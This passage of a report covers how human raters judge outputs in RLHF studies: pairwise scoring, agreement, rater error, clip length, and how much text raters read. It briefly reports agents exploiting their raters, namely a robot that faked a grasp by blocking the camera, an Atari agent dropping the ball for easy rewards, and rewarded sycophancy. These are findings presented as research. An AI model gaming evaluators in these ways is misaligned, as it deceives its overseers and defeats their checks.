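# How people judge text in human-feedback studies: reading load, length, tone and expertise

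## What raters are asked to do and how their answers are scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A person looks at two outputs and says which is better. Researchers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train the system to produce outputs people would choose, or to compare one finished system with another. Papers call the people who make the choices labelers, annotators or contractors, and this report calls them all raters. Researchers first scaled the method up in 2017, on short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They then applied it to written summaries, and later to dialogue and code. The rater's work changed a good deal over that time, although the procedure and most of the mathematics stayed the same.

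### One judgment from start to finish

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the text version in unusual detail. The prompt was a Reddit post of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the two outputs were summaries of it, written by language models or by the post's own author. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. Then they read the post and made a pairwise comparison, marking on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

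The researchers next built a reward model, which is a model trained on raters' choices to predict which output people will prefer. They took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the whole model until the summaries raters preferred tended to get higher numbers. The reward model then replaced the raters during reinforcement learning, which needs far more judgments than people can supply. Raters made about 65,000 comparisons over the project, while a single main training run used a million summaries. In that run, the system wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty kept the system from drifting too far from its starting point. The researchers could then send the new summaries to raters and repeat the process.

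*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that subtle biases in preference data pass easily to the final model, and that researchers wouldn't think to address many of them in the instructions to raters.

Raters follow the same steps when they compare video clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters two clips of one to two seconds each and told them to "select the one in which better things happen". For a simulated robot named Hopper, "better" meant that the middle of the robot moved to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Raters pressed an arrow key for left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average to answer. The instructions told them to judge only by events they saw in the clip.

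Comparing summaries is different because it can require reading much more than the two texts being compared. In an example that Stiennon and colleagues drew at random, a pet owner writes that fleas in the neighborhood have become resistant to the usual treatments. Only a drug called Comfortis has worked, and the owner worries about its side effects. In one summary, the fleas have developed resistance to most products, including Comfortis. This is false, but the sentence is short and fluent, and a rater can't spot the error from the summary alone. The other summary opens with the false claim that nothing has worked. Each summary is about 30 words long, but the rater has to read a post of more than 250 words to catch either mistake.

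Even after reading the post, raters do not always agree on which summary is better. The researchers picked a harder case to show this, in which a bride-to-be is anxious about shopping for a dress. One summary covers most of her worries but includes a doubt she never quite expresses. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second, and it is hard to call either group mistaken.

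### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry formula

Why ask for a comparison at all, when a rater could give each output a mark out of ten? Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons also fit directly into a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B:

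P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A is one point ahead, 88% if it is two points ahead, and 95% if it is three points ahead. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every output's score would not change any prediction, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere.

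To fit the scores, researchers take the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice and use minus its logarithm as the penalty. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over all the comparisons.

The formula assumes that raters often pick the lower-scoring output when the two scores are close and almost never when they are far apart. At a gap of six points, it predicts this about once in 400 comparisons. That is plausible for someone who has looked carefully at both outputs, but much less so for someone who skipped the reading or hit the wrong key, because those mistakes happen however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted preference for the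 better clip can never rise above 95%. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) accounts for carelessness by multiplying the score gap by a factor that is 1 for a rater who behaves as the formula predicts and 0 for one who chooses at random.

Other assumptions are harder to correct for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including that one number captures everything people care about in an output and that it doesn't matter which rater answers. Both are doubtful in the case of the wedding-dress post. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that when different attributes decide different comparisons, people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. It also cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of tastes among raters; researchers need rankings of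 three or more outputs.

For text, the most serious gap is probably simpler. The formula allows for random mistakes but not for a consistent bias. Suppose every rater unconsciously adds half a point to whichever summary is longer. The formula will fit those choices very well, so the fit won't reveal the bias, and the half point will be counted in r as if it were quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that preference data are judgments made under time pressure and with particular instructions, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

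### Measuring agreement

Researchers who collect preferences usually have no answer key, so they check raters against one another. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain why this number flatters the raters. Some agreement comes free: two people who toss coins over two options will match half the time. The usual correction is

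(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually reached. Take 73%, which is how often the researchers in the summary study agreed with each other. On two options the corrected figure is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. A number that looked like three quarters of the way to perfect turns out to be a little under half.

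Chance agreement can be higher than 50%. Artstein and Poesio describe two people sorting sentences into two categories, one of which accounts for 95% of the sentences. Those two would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than guessing. Chance agreement can also rise, though less sharply, in pairwise comparison when raters favor whichever output appears first. If two raters each pick the first output 70% of the time, they will match by chance on 58% of pairs, and the same 73% observed agreement is only 0.36 after correcting for chance.

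Many studies report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It can be calculated for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items. Allowing for missing ratings is useful in this field because most pairs go to a single rater and only a small pool goes to several.

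None of these measures shows that the raters are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and agree on something false.

### Random error and shared error

Suppose five raters compare two summaries. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, as when one misreads a sentence and another is tired. The majority will then be right about 94% of the time, or 98% with nine raters. Mistakes like these, which differ from rater to rater and shrink when judgments are averaged, are called random error. The arithmetic behind these percentages comes from the study of juries and voting. *Jury theorems* explains that such results often depend on voters being competent and independent.

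Suppose the longer of the two summaries contains an invented fact, and all five raters skip the source and pick the longer one. The majority is wrong because of shared error, meaning they all relied on the same cue, a surface feature used in place of checking the content. Fifty raters who relied on that cue would be wrong too.

Agreement scores make the problem worse. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time will agree on only 68% of pairs, while raters who follow length will agree on every pair where the lengths differ. A researcher who selected raters by agreement alone would wrongly keep the ones who follow length.

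Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that the independence condition often fails, arguably in every courtroom, because jurors share the same evidence. Similarly, when raters read the same two texts, a sentence that misleads one of them will tend to mislead the next. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a quality-control method for labels, gives an example in which a rater favors a longer but incorrect answer and two later checks both pass it. Someone who treats the checks as independent will take them as confirmation, though both may reflect the same bias toward longer answers.

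Data from Stiennon and colleagues suggest that most of the raters' departures from the researchers' judgments were random rather than shared. Replacing a single rater's choice with the most common choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' mistakes had been independent and the researchers always right, agreement should have reached about 81%. But the researchers often disagreed among themselves, so they could not always have been right. If they erred about as often as the raters did, the expected figure is roughly 78%, close to the observed 77%. This rough calculation treats all pairs as equally hard. It also cannot detect errors that raters and researchers had in common, and the researchers had trained the raters to match their own judgments.

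Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from two other human-feedback datasets. When they removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent, the mean rating moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only noise, the mean should have barely changed. The shift in the mean is stronger evidence than the flipped verdicts, because removing a few raters at random can also flip a close vote. The raters were judging harm, which depends more on values than on checking, so the result may not carry over to summaries or code.

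Some errors that raters share depend on the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes raters' tendency to reward answers that agree with the view in the prompt over answers that are true. This bias favors no side of any debate overall, so a researcher who looked only for a general slant in the data could miss it.

### Preregistration, and the trouble with many cues

Researchers can test many cues that might influence raters, including an answer's length, bullet points, bold type, opening sentence, number of hedges, and whether it appeared on the left. If a researcher runs independent tests of twenty cues that have no real effect, using the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. A paper that reported only that cue would look convincing even though the cue has no effect.

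Preregistration, which other fields adopted from clinical trials, is the standard defense against adjusting a study to fit its results. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes how researchers enter their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public website, which time-stamps the entry, before they begin. The plan also fixes how many judgments they will collect and which ones they will throw out. Otherwise, a researcher running a rating study could keep collecting judgments until the result looked right, or decide who counts as a careless rater after seeing what that rater chose. Researchers can depart from the plan if the final paper reports and explains the changes.

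Exploratory work needs no preregistration. Someone has to notice in the data that raters seem to like bullet points before anyone can name that one cue in advance and test it on new judgments. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest preregistering human evaluations in particular, but in 2021 they found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned preregistration. They also concede that a plan can leave gaps, and that a dishonest researcher can register several plans or register one after the study is over.

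## How people judge short clips of behavior in control tasks

Before raters compared summaries, they compared clips from control tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated or physical environment, for example by playing a video game or moving a robot arm. These studies supplied early figures for how fast raters work, how often they make mistakes and how much instruction they need. Researchers could also check raters' choices against a known standard, such as the score in an Atari game, which isn't possible in most text studies.

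### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors did most of the judging, but one of the researchers judged clips for two robot tasks because time was short. For each task, raters read one or two sentences on what counts as good behavior. For Pong, they read that knocking the ball past the opponent is good and letting it past your own paddle is bad.

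Raters were given a page of general rules for awkward cases. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play. They were also to ignore how many lives the agent had left and how it got into its situation. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because short clips are hard to follow for someone who has never played.

Raters made several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, which took 30 minutes to five hours. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25.

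To measure how much they lost by relying on people, the researchers trained separate agents on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, so 700 human answers were as useful as roughly 350 to 700 from the program. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse. Often they worked about as well as 3,300 program answers, or 40% fewer.

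On a few tasks the gap was larger, and it sometimes favored the human raters. Human answers clearly worked better on Ant, a four-legged robot that is supposed to run to the right. The instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only as a tiebreaker, which turned out to teach the robot well. The advantage seems to have come more from the instructions than from the raters. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it can learn little from the score. Raters rewarded any progress toward passing, and their agent beat one trained on the real score.

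In Qbert, by contrast, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. The player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later found some support for this. Over a short stretch of play, the scores from their reward model, when trained on human answers, did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two. Over longer stretches, they lined up well with the game's scores. Their agent also learned from recordings of an expert player, and it did about as well with human answers as with perfect ones, so imprecise judgments of single clips need not ruin the result.

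Each human result from 2017 comes from a single run, while the results for the program are averages of three or five runs, so a surprising result on any one task could be luck.

### Why the clips last a second or two

Christiano and colleagues tried single-frame clips on the robot tasks and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per clip, but less useful per frame.

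Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, so shortening them further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers therefore tried to pick the shortest clip length at which judging time grew this way.

Suppose a rater needs three seconds to work out where the robot is and which way it is facing. If the clip lasts a tenth of a second, the rater spends those three seconds and then has almost nothing to judge. A one-second clip takes only a little longer to rate and might show a whole stride. A twenty-second clip takes much longer, and most of it may repeat the same stride.

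Christiano and colleagues state the linear relationship in one sentence, without timing data. The clips in their main experiments lasted no more than two seconds. Ibarz and colleagues budgeted for 750 answers an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, on clips of 1.7 seconds, which fits the earlier figure of three to five seconds. This is decent evidence about clips that last seconds, but much weaker evidence about tasks that take minutes.

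*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used longer clips with two of the same robots, Hopper and Reacher. It found that 50 steps of simulated time were too few to judge the behavior properly and allowed up to 200, while the 2017 robot clips had covered between 15 and 60. The two studies don't directly conflict, because people in the newer one rated clips instead of comparing pairs. Someone who sees two hops side by side can tell which went farther without knowing whether either was good. The 200-step limit was set because much longer clips make it harder for the algorithm to learn, not because of the raters' patience.

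A study can also show a still picture instead of a video. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), people saw each robot's path as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene, so they could see the whole route at once. *CRED* also measured the raters' effort with a standard workload questionnaire and a question about how easy it was to choose.

### Random slips

Ibarz and colleagues kept the 10% allowance for random answers from the 2017 experiments and wrote it as

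P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

where P is the chance of a given choice under the Bradley-Terry formula and P′ is the corrected chance. The correction matters most when a rater makes an obvious mistake. Suppose a rater picks a clip that the reward model scores six points below the other. Under the plain formula, the penalty for failing to predict this is 6.0, and training will bend the scores a good deal to reduce it. With the correction the penalty is about 3.0, and widening the gap further barely raises it. One slip of the finger therefore does less damage.

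Assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time implies a 5% error rate on easy pairs, since a random answer is right half the time. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their contractors. If all of those mistakes were slips, the contractors were answering at random 10% to 20% of the time. But some of the mistakes must have come from close pairs, which the formula accounts for separately, so the rate of random answers was lower than that.

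Mistakes at this rate could explain most of the shortfall on the Atari games in 2017. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer that is wrong at random 5% of the time carries about 71% as much information as a reliable one, and an answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 53%. By this rough estimate, 5,500 human answers would be worth between 2,900 and 3,900 perfect ones, and the observed figure was often around 3,300. Christiano and colleagues also blamed inconsistency between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace of work.

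Studies differ somewhat on how much harm random mistakes do. Ibarz and colleagues corrupted the program's answers at various rates and found that 5% to 10% made little difference in most games. The exception was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare and most pairs of clips give no reason to prefer either one. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found more harm. It simulated several kinds of flawed rater on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One rater flipped 10% of its answers, and another chose more randomly the closer the two clips were. The two learning methods tested did fairly well when every answer was correct but often did badly with either of these raters.

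One reason may be that flipping 10% of answers is equivalent to answering at random 20% of the time, twice the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed. The formula that Lee and colleagues fitted also did not account for careless answers.

Lee and colleagues also found that letting a simulated rater declare a tie, or skip a pair in which neither clip showed the desired behavior, could help more than forcing a correct choice every time. They saw this on the harder tasks, such as teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Studies with human raters do not always allow ties or skips. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of robot-arm videos per task and had to choose one video every time. When two videos are equally good, a forced choice is random, but the reward model is still trained on it as a preference.

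### Mistakes with a direction

The contractors who worked for Ibarz and colleagues also made mistakes that were not slips. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model learned this preference so well that the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they punished the agent for dying, which the game's own scoring does not penalize, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant this as encouragement, but it trapped the agent in repetitive behavior that led nowhere. In all three games, human answers produced clearly worse agents than perfect answers did.

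More answers of the same kind would not have fixed these problems, and the raters were not obviously wrong. It is reasonable to think a good player should avoid dying, even if that view differs from the score. In Breakout, the wording of the instructions may also have influenced the raters. The 2017 instructions for the game begin with hitting the ball, and raters who read something similar a year later could reasonably have concluded that hitting the ball mattered most.

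Most control tasks have a stated goal, which limits disagreements like these. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) included a task without one, in which nine people labeled 50 scenarios based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. They took about 14 seconds per scenario, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46, about the same as among the researchers in the summary study. Nine people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that low agreement may have more to do with open questions than with text.

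### Judging the score or the decisions

The usual formula for clips also assumes that raters favor the clip in which the agent collects more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted that people judge clips this way. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The formula ranks the first clip higher because that car has lost no points yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

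Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the quality of the agent's decisions instead. They measured this by regret, the amount by which the agent's choices in the clip reduced the best total it could still achieve:

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

Here V is the best total available from a given position, and lower regret is better. This version is for environments without chance events. For example, if a van is five steps from its destination and loses one point per step, the best available total is −5. If it drives two steps toward the destination, it has lost 2 points and will lose at least 3 more getting there, so its regret is 0. If it drives two steps away, it has lost 2 points and will lose at least 7 more, so its regret is 4. The usual formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either clip, because the van loses 2 points in both. The regret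 version predicts that a rater will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

To test this, Knox and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a delivery van's behavior on a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep, after learning the rules by driving the van themselves. The researchers discarded anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred running into a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Under the same logarithmic penalty as before, a coin toss would score 0.69. The usual formula scored 0.62 and the regret version 0.57, so they gave the raters' actual answers probabilities of roughly 54% and 57%. The regret version fits people's judgments better, but neither formula fits them well.

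When trained on small sets of preferences, reward models that assumed regret produced near-perfect driving more often than the other version. With large sets, both versions produced near-perfect driving. Knox and colleagues point out that a weakness of their model is its assumption that raters can recognize a good decision. Raters who know less about the task are less likely to do so.

Christiano and colleagues had told their raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which discourages them from thinking about the wall ahead. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran several experiments on the delivery task and found that instructions of this kind can change what people judge. In one experiment, some raters saw each clip's total reward on the screen, some saw its regret, and others saw neither. Raters who saw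 a number shifted their choices toward it, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also shifted their choices toward that quantity. Rewording the question sometimes changed the answers too, but the effect was significant for only some of the combinations they tried.

People who learned to judge by total reward in the delivery task still did so when they rated a different game, but people who learned to judge by regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning the harder regret rule and then a new game tired people out. In support of this, the group that learned the easier rule reported better focus.

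The choice between the two formulas matters less for text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most work on language models treats a whole response as a single step, which largely removes the difference. What the screen shows and what question is asked may still affect how people judge text.

### Behavior that only looks right

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the first clip experiments, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera. From the raters' viewpoint it seemed to be holding the object, so they approved. The clip did not show enough to distinguish this from a real grasp, so even careful raters would tend to make the same mistake. Training then made the mistake more common, because the agent learned to produce whatever raters approved of.

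OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix took little work, but someone first had to notice that the robot wasn't holding anything.

Christiano and colleagues removed this kind of problem from the robot tasks in advance. The standard tasks deduct points for using too much force at the joints, but force isn't visible in a video, so the researchers took the deduction out of the true reward. This was sensible for their purposes, but it means that they found the close match between human and perfect answers on those tasks after removing a quality that raters could not see.

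People can also mark down good behavior because it looks bad. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips. Each clip's total reward was displayed above it as a reference for close cases. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total because the better-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. Their reliance on appearance is notable given what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found about displayed numbers. The paper presents this as an illustration, so it is hard to say how often it happened.

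### What these studies would lead one to expect of text

None of these studies had the same people judge both clips and text, though another study may have. Applying the findings on clips to text is therefore an inference, and a researcher who made it would have roughly these expectations.

The time needed to judge a text should rise in proportion to its length, so researchers could budget twice as long for a text twice as long. But the evidence covers only a narrow range of short clips, in which everything a rater needs is on the screen. It doesn't show how long people spend reading.

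Errors should be mostly random, because a fixed allowance for carelessness and more answers will then correct for them. The mistake rates in Atari fit this fairly well. But in Pong and Breakout, the raters had a consistent idea of good play that differed from the score, so their errors were not just random.

Brief instructions should be enough for raters. For most of the 2017 tasks, they needed only a sentence or two, plus some general rules and, for the games, five minutes of play. Raters in the delivery-van studies needed much more teaching because they had to know what every square on the grid was worth.

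Non-experts should also be able to judge these clips. In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain that a person giving feedback has to judge the behavior accurately but need not be able to perform it. They cite a study in which an agent became better at a task than the people who trained it. The argument is strongest where success is easy to see, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. Almost anyone can tell whether it succeeded, but far fewer people could write the code that makes it do one.

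Finally, when appearances are misleading, many raters are likely to make the same mistake. A few lines on the screen gave raters the information they were missing about the grasping robot, and for a summary like the one about fleas, that information is in the source post.

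## How much of a text raters read before choosing

### The time one judgment takes

To compare two summaries properly, a rater also has to read the source, which takes far longer than watching a pair of video clips. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a system to summarize novels. They cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, and the system summarized one passage at a time. They estimated that raters needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it.

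One text comparison took four minutes, 48 to 80 times as long as the three to five seconds raters spent on a pair of clips in 2017. Raters made 5,500 comparisons for a typical Atari game, which is about six hours of work at four seconds each. At four minutes each, the same number would take 367 hours, or about nine working weeks.

Reading takes up more than 60% of those four minutes, so raters can save time by making several comparisons after one reading. Wu and colleagues typically showed raters three summaries of a passage and asked about all three pairs. This cut the reading to about 0.8 minutes per comparison, which should have reduced the total to 2.3 minutes. The measured total was 1.8 minutes, perhaps because raters had fewer new summaries to take in. Comparing two summaries still took 22 to 36 times as long as comparing two clips.

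Comparisons that share summaries save reading but provide less information than unrelated ones. Someone who prefers summary A to B and B to C will almost always prefer A to C, so the third answer adds little. Three unrelated yes-or-no answers can carry 3 bits of information, but three summaries can be ranked in only six ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂(6), or about 2.58 bits. A rater who misreads the passage may also get all three comparisons wrong.

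Longer texts take longer still, though how much longer depends heavily on the rater. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models, each roughly 500 words long. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest student and 418 seconds for the slowest. The students answered six questions about each pair, which works out to 18 to 70 seconds per answer, but they had to read both stories before answering any. The whole set came to about 64,000 words. Three of the seven reported fatigue, and one of them thought it had affected the answers.

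The fastest student would have had to read at nearly 600 words a minute to finish both stories in 108 seconds, with no time left for the questions. The researchers kept this student's answers because the student was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and removing the answers changed the results by less than two percentage points. None of this shows that the student read everything. People can skim at a steady pace, and the students' votes were so evenly split that removing someone who had answered at random would have moved the overall result by only about one point.

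### Recording what raters read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built an interface to find out which parts of a text raters read, since time alone doesn't reveal this. They used it to create a dataset called PreferRead. They hired 300 crowdworkers to judge which of two responses from an AI assistant was more helpful. Each worker judged ten pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which came from a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. An average item had 356 words, with 84 in the prompt and about 136 in each response.

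The interface blurred all the text, and raters moved the mouse over the words to reveal them a little at a time. The software logged when the mouse entered and left each character, and the researchers added up these times for each word. They ignored stops shorter than 160 milliseconds, in which a reader has probably not processed the word, and stops longer than four seconds, when the reader may have been distracted. They called the share of words with any reading time left "coverage", and excluded the 1.9% of trials in which it was below 10%.

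Psychologists had already found that this method gives results comparable to eye tracking. But they had used it on texts of one or two sentences, and people may read a whole page differently.

### Skipped endings and second looks

On average, raters covered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt. These figures can understate how much they read, because people spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the", and PreferRead counts a word as skipped if the mouse passed over it quickly, even if the rater took it in.

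Raters rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response, but skipped more and more often toward the end. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping than the coverage figure does, because the 45% of an average response that raters left unread would be about 60 words.

De Langis and colleagues conjecture that raters often recognize the worse response early and stop reading it. That seems plausible, and stopping early would make sense if the beginning of a response were a good guide to the rest. But raters also returned to their chosen response more often, which gave them another chance to read words they had missed. Some of the difference in skipping may therefore have arisen after they had decided.

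In 54% of trials, raters re-read something, meaning they left the prompt or a response and later returned to it for at least a second. They went back to their chosen response in 38% of trials, to the rejected one in 25%, and to the prompt in 26%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, as if to confirm their decision before submitting it. Reading the unread end of the rejected response would often have been a better way to catch a mistake.

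Most people re-read in some of their ten trials but not all, so re-reading was not just the habit of a careful minority. People did not re-read more often when the two responses were similar in meaning, which suggests that they were not going back mainly to tell similar texts apart.

The figures also suggest that in some trials the rater chose without spending even a second on the prompt or on one of the responses. Reading all three sections takes at least two moves between them, and going back to one takes a third. If raters had read all three every time and gone back in 54% of trials, they would have averaged at least 2.54 moves, but they averaged 2.47. This inference assumes that the one-second rule applies to both figures.

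### Reading habits and agreement

De Langis and colleagues tested whether reading habits were related to agreement between raters, because they had no answer key to show whether people who read more made better choices. Agreement was only modest overall. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. In about 18% of trials, however, a rater went back and forth between the two responses, and this was more common among raters who disagreed. Raters may look back once to confirm a choice, but going back repeatedly suggests that they can't decide.

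Raters who disagreed also read the responses slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. The difference comes to about six seconds out of a minute and a half for an average pair of responses.

These are correlations, and difficult pairs could produce all of them. If two responses are almost equally good, raters will read slowly, go back and forth and still disagree. In that case, discarding slow or indecisive raters would remove people for taking care over hard cases. The statistical tests also treat the comparisons between raters as independent, although the same people and texts appear repeatedly, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

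De Langis and colleagues propose flagging unusually fast reading as a possible sign of poor quality. Their averages offer little support for this, since the raters who agreed were slightly faster. Extremely fast readers may still be careless, which averages can't show.

Coverage was almost identical for raters who agreed (58%) and those who disagreed (57%). The researchers take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of judgments. But raters who all stop before an error in the last paragraph can agree and still miss it, so equal coverage doesn't show that skimming did no harm. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response to encourage raters to finish reading.

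Raters may skip more or less text in an ordinary interface than they did with mouse tracking. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than reading it normally, and the extra effort could make people give up sooner. Of the 68 people surveyed after a pilot study, 7 made negative comments about the mouse tracking, mainly because it was slower, but some participants felt that seeing only a small patch of text helped them concentrate. The study also left out the longest tenth of the items, where raters would presumably have had the most reason to stop early.

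### Evidence from eye tracking

Eye tracking can record what people read without blurring the screen. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, in a laboratory. For each prompt, participants read two responses on separate screens, rated each one and chose the better. They could decline up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they did not know enough about the subject. The responses averaged only 58 words, and the recorded measures imply that participants spent roughly 15 seconds reading each one.

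Even under these conditions, their eyes never rested on 51% of the words. This is close to the 45% that PreferRead's raters did not cover, although these texts were less than half as long and the readers were highly educated and knew their eyes were being tracked. Low coverage alone is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. Skipped words cluster at the ends of responses, which is better evidence that raters stop early.

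Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found that participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. This seems to contradict PreferRead, whose raters skipped more of the responses they rejected. However, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues sorted the responses by the original dataset's labels, not by their own participants' choices. The rejected responses were also much shorter, so participants may have had more time to reread them. Bad writing may also take more effort to read, in which case a rater could read the first half of a poor response slowly and then skip the second.

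In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse tracking to follow 59 crowdworkers who asked language models about topics of their own choosing. Overall, people paid the most attention to the beginning of a response. They soon reached the end of short responses and went back over what they had read. With longer responses, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved through the text more slowly.

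When two responses appeared side by side, people also read the left one faster. They focused on the opening words of the right response, but slightly further down, near the top middle, on the left one. A sentence may therefore get more or less attention depending on which side it is on. As de Langis and colleagues point out, webcams are too imprecise to track the small eye movements involved in reading, so these broad patterns are more trustworthy than claims about particular words.

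Some raters read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the response at all. The last group may be larger in practice, because Chang and colleagues removed 24 of their 83 workers after checking how much of the text each had looked at and how good their written summaries were.

The researchers also tried to predict which response people would choose. Models given only the question and the two responses were right about 55% of the time, while a model that also used gaze and mouse movements was right 64% of the time. The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested the model on. Some real improvement is plausible, since people tend to spend longer on a response they like. Gaze and mouse movements can therefore help predict a preference, but they can't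 show whether it was well founded.

### Cutting the reading

None of these studies gave raters different time limits or randomly assigned them texts of different lengths, so they can't show how much accuracy raters lose by hurrying. Some set a minimum time. For example, Chang and colleagues required people to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. Two other projects offer some evidence of what happens when researchers redesign the task to make the reading easier.

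Wu and colleagues trained a system to summarize novels without requiring raters to read a whole novel to provide training data. The system summarized passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, raters judged a summary only against the text it was based on, which above the lowest level was a series of earlier summaries. Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a full novel and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as they took for one of these smaller tasks.

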